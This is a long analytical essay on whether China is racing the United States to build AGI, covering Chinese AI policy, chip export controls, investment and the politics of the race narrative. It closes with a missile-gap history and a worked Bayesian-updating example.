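Outsiders can sometimes tell when research becomes secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that they were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. The largest AI data centres are also hard to hide, because they use as much electricity as a city. But a project could escape notice in its first months, and so could a secret order to a company that kept publishing its less important work.

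By these signs the United States isn't in a state-led sprint either. Private companies pay for its largest models and compete with one another. Rendall and colleagues add that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, such as by letting Nvidia sell its H200 to China under certain conditions, which suggests that the government has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race. If OpenAI's ambition to build AGI is evidence that America is racing, the ambitions of Chinese companies are the same kind of evidence about China. Neither country has a government program like the Manhattan Project, so a definition of racing that requires one would exclude both.

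### What Beijing's plans contain

The AI+ Initiative is China's most comprehensive national plan for AI, and according to Transformer it doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. Like the 2015 Internet+ plan, it aims to get industries to use the technology, and its most urgent goals are to boost the economy and cope with demographic change. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, does commit the country to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". This shows that the planners have thought about AGI, but it gives no ministry anything to deliver, whereas the State Council's 2017 plan set dated targets and specified the industry's intended value in yuan.

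The phrase is weaker still in Chinese, because the term for AGI, 通用人工智能, is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a tool with many uses more than a machine that equals a person. China's top economic planning body, writing in the state newspaper People's Daily, compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. A country gets rich from electricity by using it in its factories, and it matters little who built the first generator. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals five years ahead.

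Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, called China "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled" in a podcast with his colleague Ryan Hass (2026), *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* He said that Beijing takes AI very seriously and wants it in manufacturing, schools, hospitals, drug discovery and government offices, but that AGI is not the overriding goal even for most of the Chinese founders who talk about it.

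Official support for open-weight models fits this reading. *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) traces that support to the 2017 plan, which made open sharing one of its basic principles. In 2024 the foreign ministry announced a programme to share models and expertise with developing countries. A government that expected the best model to bring it decisive power would be unlikely to encourage companies to give their models away. This evidence would be stronger if Chinese models were in the lead, because a company gives up less by releasing a model that is some months behind the frontier, and the release wins users.

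### Where the chips and the money go

Transformer reports no concerted move by the Chinese government to centralise computing power, and calls such a move a necessary condition for any serious state-led attempt at AGI. Osaji, however, describes some central control over computing. Under the new five-year plan, the central government decides where data centres go, because local governments had been building them with little idea of demand or electricity supply. The state is also creating a National Unified Computing Power Network, through which companies can use idle machines in other people's data centres. Since 2022 another programme has concentrated heavy computing work in western provinces, where energy is easier to get.

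This is a kind of centralisation, but it serves many users with different jobs. Training one frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips that constantly exchange data, preferably in one place, so spare machines scattered across provinces are poorly suited to it. The network could still matter later, because a government that already knows where its computing power is and can reassign some of it could start a sprint faster.

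China invests far less in AI than America does. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, raised a total of about $2 billion from its funding rounds and stock-market listing, while Microsoft has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Chan cited estimates that American spending on data centres and computing will reach a trillion dollars or more in 2027. David Edelman, a former Obama administration official who appeared with him, thought it highly likely that Nvidia, Apple, Google and Amazon have more spare cash than the Communist Party could currently muster for AI, though he invited others to check the sums.

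If Edelman is right, the low spending total is weak evidence of China's intentions, because China might want to spend more and be unable to. How China uses the chips it has is better evidence. A government that badly wanted AGI and had too few chips would have more reason to put them all in one project than a government with plenty. Beijing has left China's chips divided among companies that are fighting a price war.

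Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, gave Transformer a practical reason for the Chinese approach. She said Chinese labs would be unwise to bet everything on scaling because they have fewer advanced chips and less capital, whereas China has plenty of industry and industrial data. Both sides of the argument can use this explanation. If scarcity explains the restraint, the restraint could end when the scarcity does, and supporters of chip controls can argue that the controls are working.

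Some prominent Chinese scientists don't think large language models lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, both argue that real AGI needs a body and experience of the physical world. A state effort based on this view would consist largely of robots and sensors, so an analyst looking for one giant data centre would miss it. But it would also be a different race from the one in the narrative, in which AGI comes from more computing power.

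### The case that China is racing, or soon will be

The most direct evidence for a Chinese race comes from company heads. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has called AGI the company's primary objective, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Amadori and colleagues. They count Alibaba among the established companies explicitly aiming for superintelligence. Executives at DeepSeek and Zhipu have also said they want to build AGI. In October 2025 NBC News reported that China was starting to talk about superintelligence and that some Americans had noticed. Rendall and colleagues, who don't think China is racing to superintelligence, list that report as a source for the opposing view.

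Edelman gives a more careful version of the opposing view. He agrees with Chan that "race" oversimplifies, and he thinks American politicians often use the word to justify policies after the fact. But he believes that racing is "more baked into the dynamic in China", where he sees a political and economic imperative built around it. China's quick progress fits that description, since its models trail by only four to eight months. Some of its companies may have broken rules to stay that close. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) relays Anthropic's allegation that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy from its models in more than 16 million exchanges. If true, this would show that those companies are in a great hurry, but not that the state directed them.

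Chip policy is the clearest case of the Chinese state spending heavily. According to Chan, China is trying to reproduce almost the whole global semiconductor industry at home, including lithography machines, chemicals and design software, which he believes no single country has ever attempted. China would need such an industry to pursue AGI, but also to keep making phones and cars under American sanctions. Chan thinks the export controls pushed Beijing to redouble its efforts. The chip programme would make a later sprint to AGI possible, but it would probably exist even if China had no plan for one.

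Aschenbrenner's argument can hold even if China isn't racing today, because he was predicting a later mobilisation. On this view, official plans from 2025 and 2026 are weak evidence about a decision that Chinese leaders will make only once AGI is visibly close, and the United States could lose its lead while waiting for proof. The US-China Commission's call for an American Manhattan Project can be defended on the same grounds. Dario Amodei's case for chip controls similarly depends on what China is able to build. He warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it were allowed to build powerful AI first. Chinese companies would only have to build it first, and the state could decide later how to use it.

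This is a serious argument, but it changes the claim from "China is racing" to "China will race", and the new claim needs its own evidence. Anyone who makes this prediction should be able to say what change would confirm it, such as the sudden transfer of chips from private companies to a state project, and roughly when to expect it. Otherwise the prediction would be as consistent with a decade of Chinese restraint as with a crash programme.

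Supporters of the race narrative are right that published plans are a poor guide to secret intentions. Beijing writes these plans for local officials and companies, and a hidden goal wouldn't appear in them. But the fact that they don't mention AGI is still some evidence that China isn't racing to build it, because Chinese officials and state banks use national plans to decide what to support. A project large enough to absorb much of the country's computing power would need the cooperation of many people who had received no public instruction to help.

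### "The Most Dangerous Fiction"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who with Stephen Cave warned about the rhetoric of an AI race in 2018, argues against the narrative in "The Most Dangerous Fiction", a 2026 book chapter. In a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, he concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He accepts, in a passage quoted by Amadori and colleagues, that AI might at some point let the leader hold or widen its lead indefinitely, but he disputes that China is acting on that idea. He calls the fiction dangerous partly because it could become self-fulfilling.

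An episode from 2017 illustrates his complaint. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. No such project has come to light in the nine years since.

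Rendall and colleagues cautiously agree with Ó hÉigeartaigh. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they find that China isn't obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, "at any rate in public". They cite several analysts for this, including Paul Triolo, and also use his 2025 essay "A costly illusion of control" to argue that the United States could lose such a race if one began.

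The agreement among these writers is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because some of their work overlaps. The Transformer article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Rendall and colleagues cite both that paper and his chapter. Sheehan, Chan and Ng add more weight because they are China specialists at separate institutions. "Fiction" fits the idea of a state sprint, but it is too strong a word for some of what people call a race. Wu's ambitions for Alibaba are real, and so is the pressure that Chinese companies put on American prices.

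### The talks of autumn 2026

China's leaders have also asked for international rules on AI. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in November 2025, Xi Jinping proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation and called AI a "public good for the international community", as Pakistan's Dawn reported in *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. The United States has rejected attempts to regulate AI through international bodies.

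During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to open a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the official Chinese announcement. The White House added that the two leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Trump then told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said that China wanted to stop American progress because China was behind, and he put the American lead at a year or more. Independent tests of released models suggest a shorter lead.

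On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected each side in the talks to share its best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, as EconoTimes noted in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

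On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again at the APEC summit in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department announced new limits on overseas data centres through which Chinese companies had been using advanced American chips. Exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day of the meeting.

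At that meeting Xi called for the two countries to work together against the safety risks of AI and keep it always under human control, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The same day Trump promised the assembled leaders that he would oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI, according to WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026). He had told Fox News that Nvidia might sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

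None of this is strong evidence about Chinese intentions. A country with no interest in a sprint would welcome safety talks, but so would one that was sprinting and losing, since common rules might slow the leader down. Trump interprets Xi's proposals the second way. The United States and the Soviet Union opened a hotline in 1963 and kept building missiles for another two decades. The exchange on testing could become more informative if it gets into detail, because a government with a secret model would have to keep its testers out of the talks or let them reveal something.

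### What the evidence supports

The commercial race is real, and the Chinese state encourages it. According to Osaji, Alibaba's Qwen had become the world's most widely adopted family of open-weight models by October 2025. Edelman says American companies tell him privately that they are uneasy about running Chinese models but do so anyway because the models cost about 5% as much as American ones. Coming first may bring only a brief advantage. Arbel and Tokson argue that the commercial race has no finish line, since customers can switch models easily and rivals learn from each release. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later.

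China is unlikely to have begun a state sprint for AGI by November 2026. The best evidence is that Beijing has left scarce chips with competing companies and let their researchers keep publishing. The calculation that gave the whole race narrative a 33% chance assigned each of its five claims a probability of 80%. Lowering claim (c) to 20% and leaving the other four unchanged gives 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or about 8%. The probability of Aschenbrenner's version falls much less, because it requires only that China mobilise in time to matter. The chance of that is much harder to estimate. Chip scarcity is one reason for China's present restraint, and Chinese chipmakers are working to end the shortage.

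Military competition is the hardest of the three to assess from public sources, because the Chinese forces' progress is mostly secret and cyber weapons are hard for outsiders to count. Both armed forces want AI. China declared in its 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", and the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has called military AI a race in which "speed wins". Chan worries that China could be first to get a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos and try it out on American defences. Edelman worries about an accident. If an air-defence system that used some AI brought down a plane, both governments might be unable to explain what had happened, and they would have less time than in past crises to talk before someone fired back.

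## Why does the race narrative survive evidence against it?

By the autumn of 2026, independent tests had put Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones, and there was little sign of a Chinese state sprint for AGI. Neither fact weakened the race narrative much. Many people took DeepSeek's R1 as confirmation of the narrative, though it had at first looked like bad news for it. Within days of R1's release, Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, told his colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of October 1957 that convinced many Americans their country had fallen behind.

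The comparison between R1 and Sputnik was loose. Sputnik was the first artificial satellite, while R1 was a rival to a model that OpenAI had released four months earlier. In *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, Huw Roberts reserved the phrase "Sputnik moment" for a case in which China actually overtook the United States, and he thought R1 fell short of that. But the phrase remained in use, and eighteen months later the Chinese state newspaper Global Times was using it to praise GLM-5.2.

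Individual biases explain some of the race narrative's persistence. But the narrative would be hard to dislodge even among people who reason well, because its defenders can usually blame a failed prediction on something else, and because acting on the narrative produces new evidence for it.

### One chip, four readings

*The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares four sets of texts about DeepSeek from the months after R1 came out: American government documents, articles from the Chinese state outlet Xinhuanet, discussions on Reddit, and discussions on Zhihu, a Chinese site where many engineers post. Liu and Widder looked at what each group wrote about chips, the scale of computing and open models.

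Reactions differed most over the H800, the export-compliant Nvidia chip on which DeepSeek had trained its models. American officials thought the export controls had loopholes. A House committee accused Nvidia of designing chips to get round the controls, and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. Xinhuanet's writers argued that the controls had failed, that they had only forced Chinese companies to innovate, and that DeepSeek had shown Washington could not hold those companies back. Engineers on Zhihu cheered too, but pointed out that DeepSeek still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. On Reddit, users mostly brought up the chip to talk about Nvidia's share price.

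Both official readings accept that a Chinese company built a strong model despite the controls. They disagree about what would have happened under tighter controls, and R1's release couldn't settle that disagreement. According to RUSI, DeepSeek got its H800s before October 2023, when the United States first restricted them. A model trained on chips that were legal at the time is weak evidence about the effects of a rule that would have blocked their sale.

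A shrinking gap between the two countries' models can also support opposite conclusions. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, cites figures showing that the performance gap fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. He argues for keeping safety rules because a lead that disappears within months isn't worth giving them up for. Supporters of deregulation conclude from the same trend that America has to hurry. The two sides disagree about how much a few months' lead is worth, which is claim (d) in the narrative and which test scores can't settle.

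Liu and Widder go further and conclude that the race isn't a fact that exists apart from what commentators write about it. Their texts can't establish this, because they show how officials and enthusiasts interpreted a chip. Showing whether companies or governments are competing would take other evidence, such as budgets and prices. Their labels also describe the dominant view in each set of texts, and people who post about AI on Reddit or Zhihu aren't typical of the public. Their narrower finding is sound. Each government drew the lesson that suited its existing policy, and neither had to get a fact wrong to do it.

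### Blaming a side assumption

The French physicist Pierre Duhem explained in 1906 how a hypothesis can survive evidence against it. He argued that an experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation, because scientists derive the prediction from the hypothesis together with other assumptions, such as assumptions about their instruments. If hypothesis H and assumption A together imply an observation, and the observation doesn't occur, then at least one of them is false. Logic alone can't determine which, so a defender of H can always give up A.

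Claim (e), that chip controls can preserve a lead, did not by itself imply anything about January 2025. To predict that DeepSeek would struggle, a supporter also had to assume that the controls covered the chips that mattered, that nobody was smuggling chips, that the rules had been in force long enough to hurt DeepSeek, and that DeepSeek wasn't learning from American models' outputs. After R1, different supporters of the controls gave up different assumptions. The House committee suspected smuggling, Roberts pointed to the timing, and OpenAI alleged distillation.

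Giving up a side assumption is often right. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path Newton's theory predicted. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and dropped the assumption that astronomers knew all the planets. He calculated where an unseen planet would have to be, and in September 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within one degree of the spot. Le Verrier later tried the same method on Mercury, whose orbit also differed slightly from the prediction. He proposed a planet called Vulcan close to the sun, but nobody found it. In 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity.

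In 1970, the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to tell good changes to a theory from bad ones. He wrote that researchers protect a "hard core" of claims with a belt of assumptions that they are willing to change. A change is progressive if it makes new predictions and at least some of them come true. If it only explains away the last failure, the research programme is degenerating.

Roberts's explanation does make a new prediction. If DeepSeek succeeded because the controls hadn't yet taken full effect, Chinese labs should have fallen further behind as the rules tightened and their old chips aged. By mid-2026 the measured lag had hardly grown overall and had shrunk in hacking, but the chip shortages that DeepSeek and Z.ai reportedly ran into later that year are closer to what he expected. Outsiders can also check the smuggling explanation, because if it is right, Chinese labs should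 lose ground whenever Washington closes a loophole.

Other ways of defending the race narrative make no predictions. Qian describes Americans who accept that China is behind on benchmarks and then ask whether the benchmarks miss something, or whether China has a secret advantage that will soon speed it up. Unless someone says what the advantage is and when it will appear, the claim that it exists is compatible with a lag of two months or two years.

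Chinese state media protect their own story in a similar way. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, researchers quoted in Global Times' *How the US seeks to sideline Chinese open-source AI* (2026) called published security tests of Chinese models a typical tactic for scaring customers away. A reader who accepts this can dismiss any bad result in advance. The suspicion had some basis, because Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, had written in July that the American government should create regulatory risk around the use of Chinese open models. But the test results, such as the number of hacking tasks K3 completed, don't depend on his motives.

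The race narrative is easier to protect than most theories because it combines five claims. Someone who loses an argument about chip controls can turn to China's intentions, and after losing that argument, to the danger of being wrong. Each shift may be reasonable, but it should leave the speaker less confident in the whole narrative. People who keep talking about "the race" rarely mention that they have dropped part of it.

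### Who uses the narrative, and for what

"When the Chips are Down" (2026), a paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, traces who promoted the race narrative and what they wanted from it. One of the co-authors set out much of the argument in Transformer. Companies have used the narrative to argue for policies that contradict one another:

| Who | What they wanted | How they used the race |
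|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, in 2018 | No tight limits on uses such as facial recognition | America would fall behind Chinese competitors |
| Scale AI and Palantir | More Pentagon spending on AI | China or other adversaries would dominate warfare |
| Anthropic | Tighter chip controls | China could overtake America if it built powerful AI first |
| Nvidia | Looser chip controls | America wins by sharing its technology with the world |
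| Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm, in 2024 | Defeat of a California AI safety bill | The bill would let China take the lead |
| OpenAI, in 2025 | Faster data-centre construction and looser copyright rules | China would otherwise prevail with authoritarian AI |

The race narrative has so many uses that it doesn't depend on any one policy. When the Trump administration turned away from the idea of imminent AGI, Nvidia already had another version of the race to offer. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer it was an open secret in Washington that attaching the word "China" to anything would get it done.

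DeepSeek's release of R1 showed how quickly people could use a new event to defend a decision already made. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said R1 proved that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI. Trump had revoked it on the day R1 came out, so the model can't have been his reason.

The race narrative has been used longest to oppose regulation. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, found that industry had used it against a federal privacy law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and an AI accountability bill. At Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 Senate hearing, a photographer captured his prepared response to any proposal to break up Facebook, which was that a break-up "strengthens Chinese companies". More recently, by the institute's account, companies and officials have also used the race to justify subsidies, public investment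 and export controls. Its use to justify export controls made the narrative less convenient for some companies, such as Nvidia and Oracle, which lose sales when Washington restricts chip exports.

The race argument doesn't always persuade lawmakers. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The ban's supporters warned that America would lose the race to China without it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

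People who argue this way seldom estimate how much a rule would slow a company down. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the cost of the required safety testing at about a thousandth of the cost of training a leading model, or roughly 1% once staff time, complexity and delay are included. If a developer's training budget triples every year, it grows by 1% about every three days. A rule that costs 1% would therefore set the developer back by about three days, compared with a lead over China of four to eight months. The 1% estimate came from informal conversations with AI lab employees. A rule that held up each release for several months would set the developer back much further.

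### A moving finish line

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that American companies slow down, but by no more than their lead over China allowed. He wanted that lead to be as large as possible. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, a journal article published by the research firm Rhodium Group, argues more broadly that no government or company has a clear picture of what winning would look like.

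People haven't agreed on what would count as winning the race, so when they see a good result on one measure, they look for a worse one on another. Qian lists six areas Americans worry about when benchmarks show China behind: talent, electricity, data, commercial success, the use of open-weight models, and the spread of AI through the economy. She thinks most of these worries are exaggerated or irrelevant. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and Chinese labs lack advanced chips to run on it. On talent, of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025.

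Tracking many measures makes alarming news very likely. Suppose China's overall position doesn't change, but each of the six areas has a 30% chance in any year of producing striking news in China's favour. If the areas are independent, the chance of at least one such story is 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88%. A newspaper could run a "China is catching up" article nearly every year without a factual error. If unfavourable news is equally likely, someone looking for signs of Chinese weakness could find them just as often.

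Adding a measure can still be right, because a country could lead in the best models and gain little if the world's factories and offices ran on another country's cheaper ones. Business Standard's *How China using cheap AI will get the world hooked* argues that widely used Chinese tools could create global dependence even while America stays ahead on most elite benchmarks. The problem is choosing the measure after seeing the results. Roberts avoided this in early 2025 by naming two developments that would count as a real Sputnik moment: China pulling ahead in productivity by using AI better, or its scientists succeeding with a different technical approach, such as AI modelled on the brain. A chatbot that nearly matched the American ones could not meet that standard, however cheap it was.

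### Spending and restrictions that become evidence

The sociologist Robert Merton described the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948 with the example of a sound bank. Depositors hear a false rumour that the bank is failing, rush to withdraw their money, and so make it fail. The people who spread the rumour can then cite the failure as proof that they were right. Liu and Widder see a similar loop in AI. Officials and companies use claims about a race to justify spending, restrictions and new institutions, and then cite those measures as proof that a race is on.

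The loop is easiest to follow with chips. Washington restricted sales, Nvidia made a slower chip that complied, and a Chinese lab did well with it. American officials then cited the result as a reason for more restrictions. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that the restrictions raised Chinese developers' costs and made planning harder, and that the developers adapted with software improvements and models that need less computing power. According to Global Times, which gives no source for the figures, China's self-sufficiency in AI chips rose from about 10% in 2021 to 41% in 2026. An American analyst can read that rise as a sign of Chinese ambition or as a response to the restrictions.

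Corporate spending followed a similar pattern after DeepSeek. Roberts wrote in January 2025 that R1 would be a turning point only if investors lost interest in ever-larger models, and they did not. Four days after R1 came out, Meta announced that it would spend $60 billion to $65 billion on data centres and other capital projects that year. In early February Alphabet said it planned to spend about $75 billion, up from about $52 billion in 2024, and Amazon about $100 billion, up from about $83 billion. Microsoft had already announced $80 billion for its financial year, which brought the total for the four companies to more than $300 billion. By October Alphabet had raised its figure above $90 billion. American officials argued that efficient Chinese models made it more urgent to build quickly.

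This spending mostly shows that executives believed claim (a), that more computing power reliably produces better models. They had formed that belief largely from results that outsiders had also seen, so anyone who already knew those results and treated the spending as further evidence would be counting the same evidence twice. The spending is new evidence to the extent that executives were acting on unpublished results, as some of them probably were. Companies also spent part of the money because customers were paying to use the machines.

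Talk of a race also affects people in China. Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. According to Transformer, one Chinese participant said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules. In September 2026 a DeepSeek researcher, Liu Shengyu, wrote that he had no choice but to join "the cruel arms race", according to ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. He was referring to the companies automating his own speciality, but he also said he had stayed at DeepSeek partly because he didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. ChinaTalk connects his hostility with Amodei's accusations against the Chinese system. One engineer's blog is weak evidence about China as a whole, though many readers agreed with him.

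If China began a crash AI programme, it would be hard to tell what that showed about the race narrative. Suppose, for illustration, that China has a 10% chance of starting one in the next five years if the United States doesn't, and a 40% chance if it does. The United States, fearing a Chinese programme, goes first, and China follows. Out of 100 such situations, China would follow in 40, and in 30 of those it would not have acted without the American programme. There would therefore be a 75% chance that the American warnings of a race had helped cause the Chinese programme, yet the people who gave them would say that events had proved them right.

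Acting on a forecast can also prevent it from coming true. If China stays behind the United States because of chip controls, that doesn't show that the people who called for the controls were wrong to worry. This defence is fair, but it makes the forecast hard to test. Supporters can treat a continuing American lead as proof that the controls work and a shrinking one as proof that they should be tighter.

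### When a narrative deserves to survive

None of this makes the narrative false, because a true one would also attract people with something to sell. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*, which is a series of essays. According to Transformer, the fund manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres. He would have had the same reason to start it if the essays were entirely true.

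A speaker's interest matters when a reader has only the speaker's word to go on. If Nvidia would say that selling chips to China helps America whether or not it does, its statement is not evidence either way, though its arguments still need an answer. People who speak against their earlier position deserve more attention. Eric Schmidt, whose 2021 commission wanted a lasting American lead in chips, has since said that hardware controls "failed to stop China", according to Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper with an interest in publicizing that view.

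Critics of the narrative have interests too. Transformer discloses that its main funder, the foundation Coefficient Giving, also funded two of the research organisations that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking. Safety advocates benefit if people believe there is no race, because that belief removes an argument against the rules they want.

The narrative also survives partly because some of it is true. Graylin, who argues against it, accepts that the competition with China is real. In June 2026 Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* reported that DeepSeek hoped to at least double all its departments and become a driving force in developing AGI, and that Zhipu planned to spend the proceeds of a stock-market listing on the same goal. Someone who took the narrative to mean only that Chinese companies want to build AGI had no reason to change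 their mind that summer.

Often the evidence didn't bear on the claim that survived. R1 was relevant to whether capability depends on large amounts of computing power and whether chip controls work, but barely relevant to what Beijing wants or whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. Someone with firm views on both of the latter questions in December 2024 could reasonably have held them just as firmly in February 2025. People who became more confident of all five claims after R1 are harder to defend.

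### The missile gap

Americans have had to judge an alarming account of a rival's technology before, and evidence settled that case within four years. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik that October. American intelligence agencies then had to estimate how many of these missiles it would build. In December 1957 they expected up to ten prototypes to be ready sometime between mid-1958 and mid-1959. By August 1958 they thought the Soviet Union could have 100 missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962.

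These were estimates of what Soviet industry could produce, but politicians and newspapers often treated them as forecasts. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev made the large numbers easier to believe by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. The military services' own interests also played a part in the estimates. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers, tended to give the highest estimates, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave lower ones.

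American U-2 spy planes had flown over the Soviet Union since 1956 without finding a large missile force, but they had photographed too little of the country to rule one out. The flights ended after Soviet forces shot one down in May 1960. That August, a capsule from an American Corona satellite brought back film covering more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. After further satellite missions, American intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet missile launchers in September 1961 to between 10 and 25, fewer than the United States had.

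The photographs could settle the question because it was about how many large objects were on the ground. The first Soviet intercontinental missiles needed huge launch pads and railway lines to supply them, which took a long time to build and were hard to hide. Hawks and doves agreed on what counted as a missile. The satellites covered enough of the country that not seeing launch pads was evidence that they weren't there, and the difference between 500 missiles and 25 was too large to explain away.

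A new AI model is much weaker evidence. It shows that its maker can do at least this much, but not what the maker is keeping private or what the state intends. Analysts even disagree about how many months behind the model is. The closest thing in AI to a launch pad is a large data centre, which a satellite can photograph. Images of one enormous, guarded Chinese site would be strong evidence of a state sprint, and years of searching without finding one would count against it. But photographs can't show whether the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the others.

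The arms race continued even after the United States learned that the Soviet Union was behind in missiles. The United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles during the 1960s. The Soviet Union spent the decade catching up, and by about 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

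## How much should one piece of evidence change a probability?

Evidence should raise the probability of a claim only if it was more likely to turn up if the claim is true than if it is false, and the size of the rise depends on how much more likely. The rule for calculating this comes from an essay by the British clergyman Thomas Bayes, published in the 1760s after his death. A forecaster can use it to quantify the difference between the satellite photographs that ended the argument over the missile gap in 1961 and the 2025 release of R1, which did not end any argument about the AI race.

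### Bayes' rule in two lines

Call the claim H and the evidence E. P(H) is the prior, the probability of the claim before the evidence arrives, and P(H | E) is the posterior, its probability once the evidence is in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) defines the posterior as P(H and E) divided by P(E), which is the share of all the cases with E in which H is also true. P(H and E) is in turn P(H) × P(E | H), the chance that the claim is true times the chance of seeing the evidence if it is. The same goes for "not H", so:

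P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

P(not H | E) = P(not H) × P(E | not H) / P(E)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(E) and leaves:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% gives odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and a probability of 50% gives odds of 1. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability again. The likelihood ratio is P(E | H) divided by P(E | not H), where H is the claim and E is the evidence.

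The encyclopedia gives an example in which every input can be counted. Of about 275 million Americans alive on 1 January 2000, 2.4 million died that year, so the odds that a randomly chosen American died were about 0.0088. About 57% of those who died were 75 or older, compared with 5.6% of those who lived. Learning that the person was 75 or older therefore multiplies the odds by about ten, to 0.089, which is a probability of 8.2%. A direct count gives the same answer, since 1.36 million of the 16.6 million people in that age group died.

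### One release, two claims

Suppose a Chinese company releases a model that is cheap to use and that independent tests put less than a year behind the best American models, as with DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. How much should the release change the probability someone assigns to two of the race narrative's claims? The inputs below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

Someone who has noticed that Beijing leaves scarce chips with rival companies might start with a 20% probability that China is running a state sprint for AGI. A sprint would help Chinese researchers build strong models, but it might pull chips away from commercial companies and keep the results secret, so suppose the chance of a strong Chinese model being released during a sprint is 0.5. Without a sprint, the companies would still be competing for customers, so suppose the chance is 0.4. The likelihood ratio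 is then 0.5/0.4, or 1.25, which raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.3125 and the probability from 20% to about 24%.

Here is the same calculation in whole numbers. China is sprinting in 200 of 1,000 imaginary cases. The release happens in 100 of those 200 cases and in 320 of the other 800. So China is sprinting in 100 of the 420 cases with a release, or about 24%.

The second claim, that chip controls keep Chinese labs over a year behind, has a prior of 50%. If it is true, such a release should almost never happen, so I set the likelihood at 0.05 to allow for a fluke or for tests that overstate the model's ability. If it is false, 0.5 seems fair, because a lab could be close to the frontier and still charge a high price. The likelihood ratio is 0.1, so the odds fall from 1 to 0.1 and the probability falls to about 9%. The release lowers the probability of this claim by about 41 percentage points,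 compared with a change of four points for the first claim.

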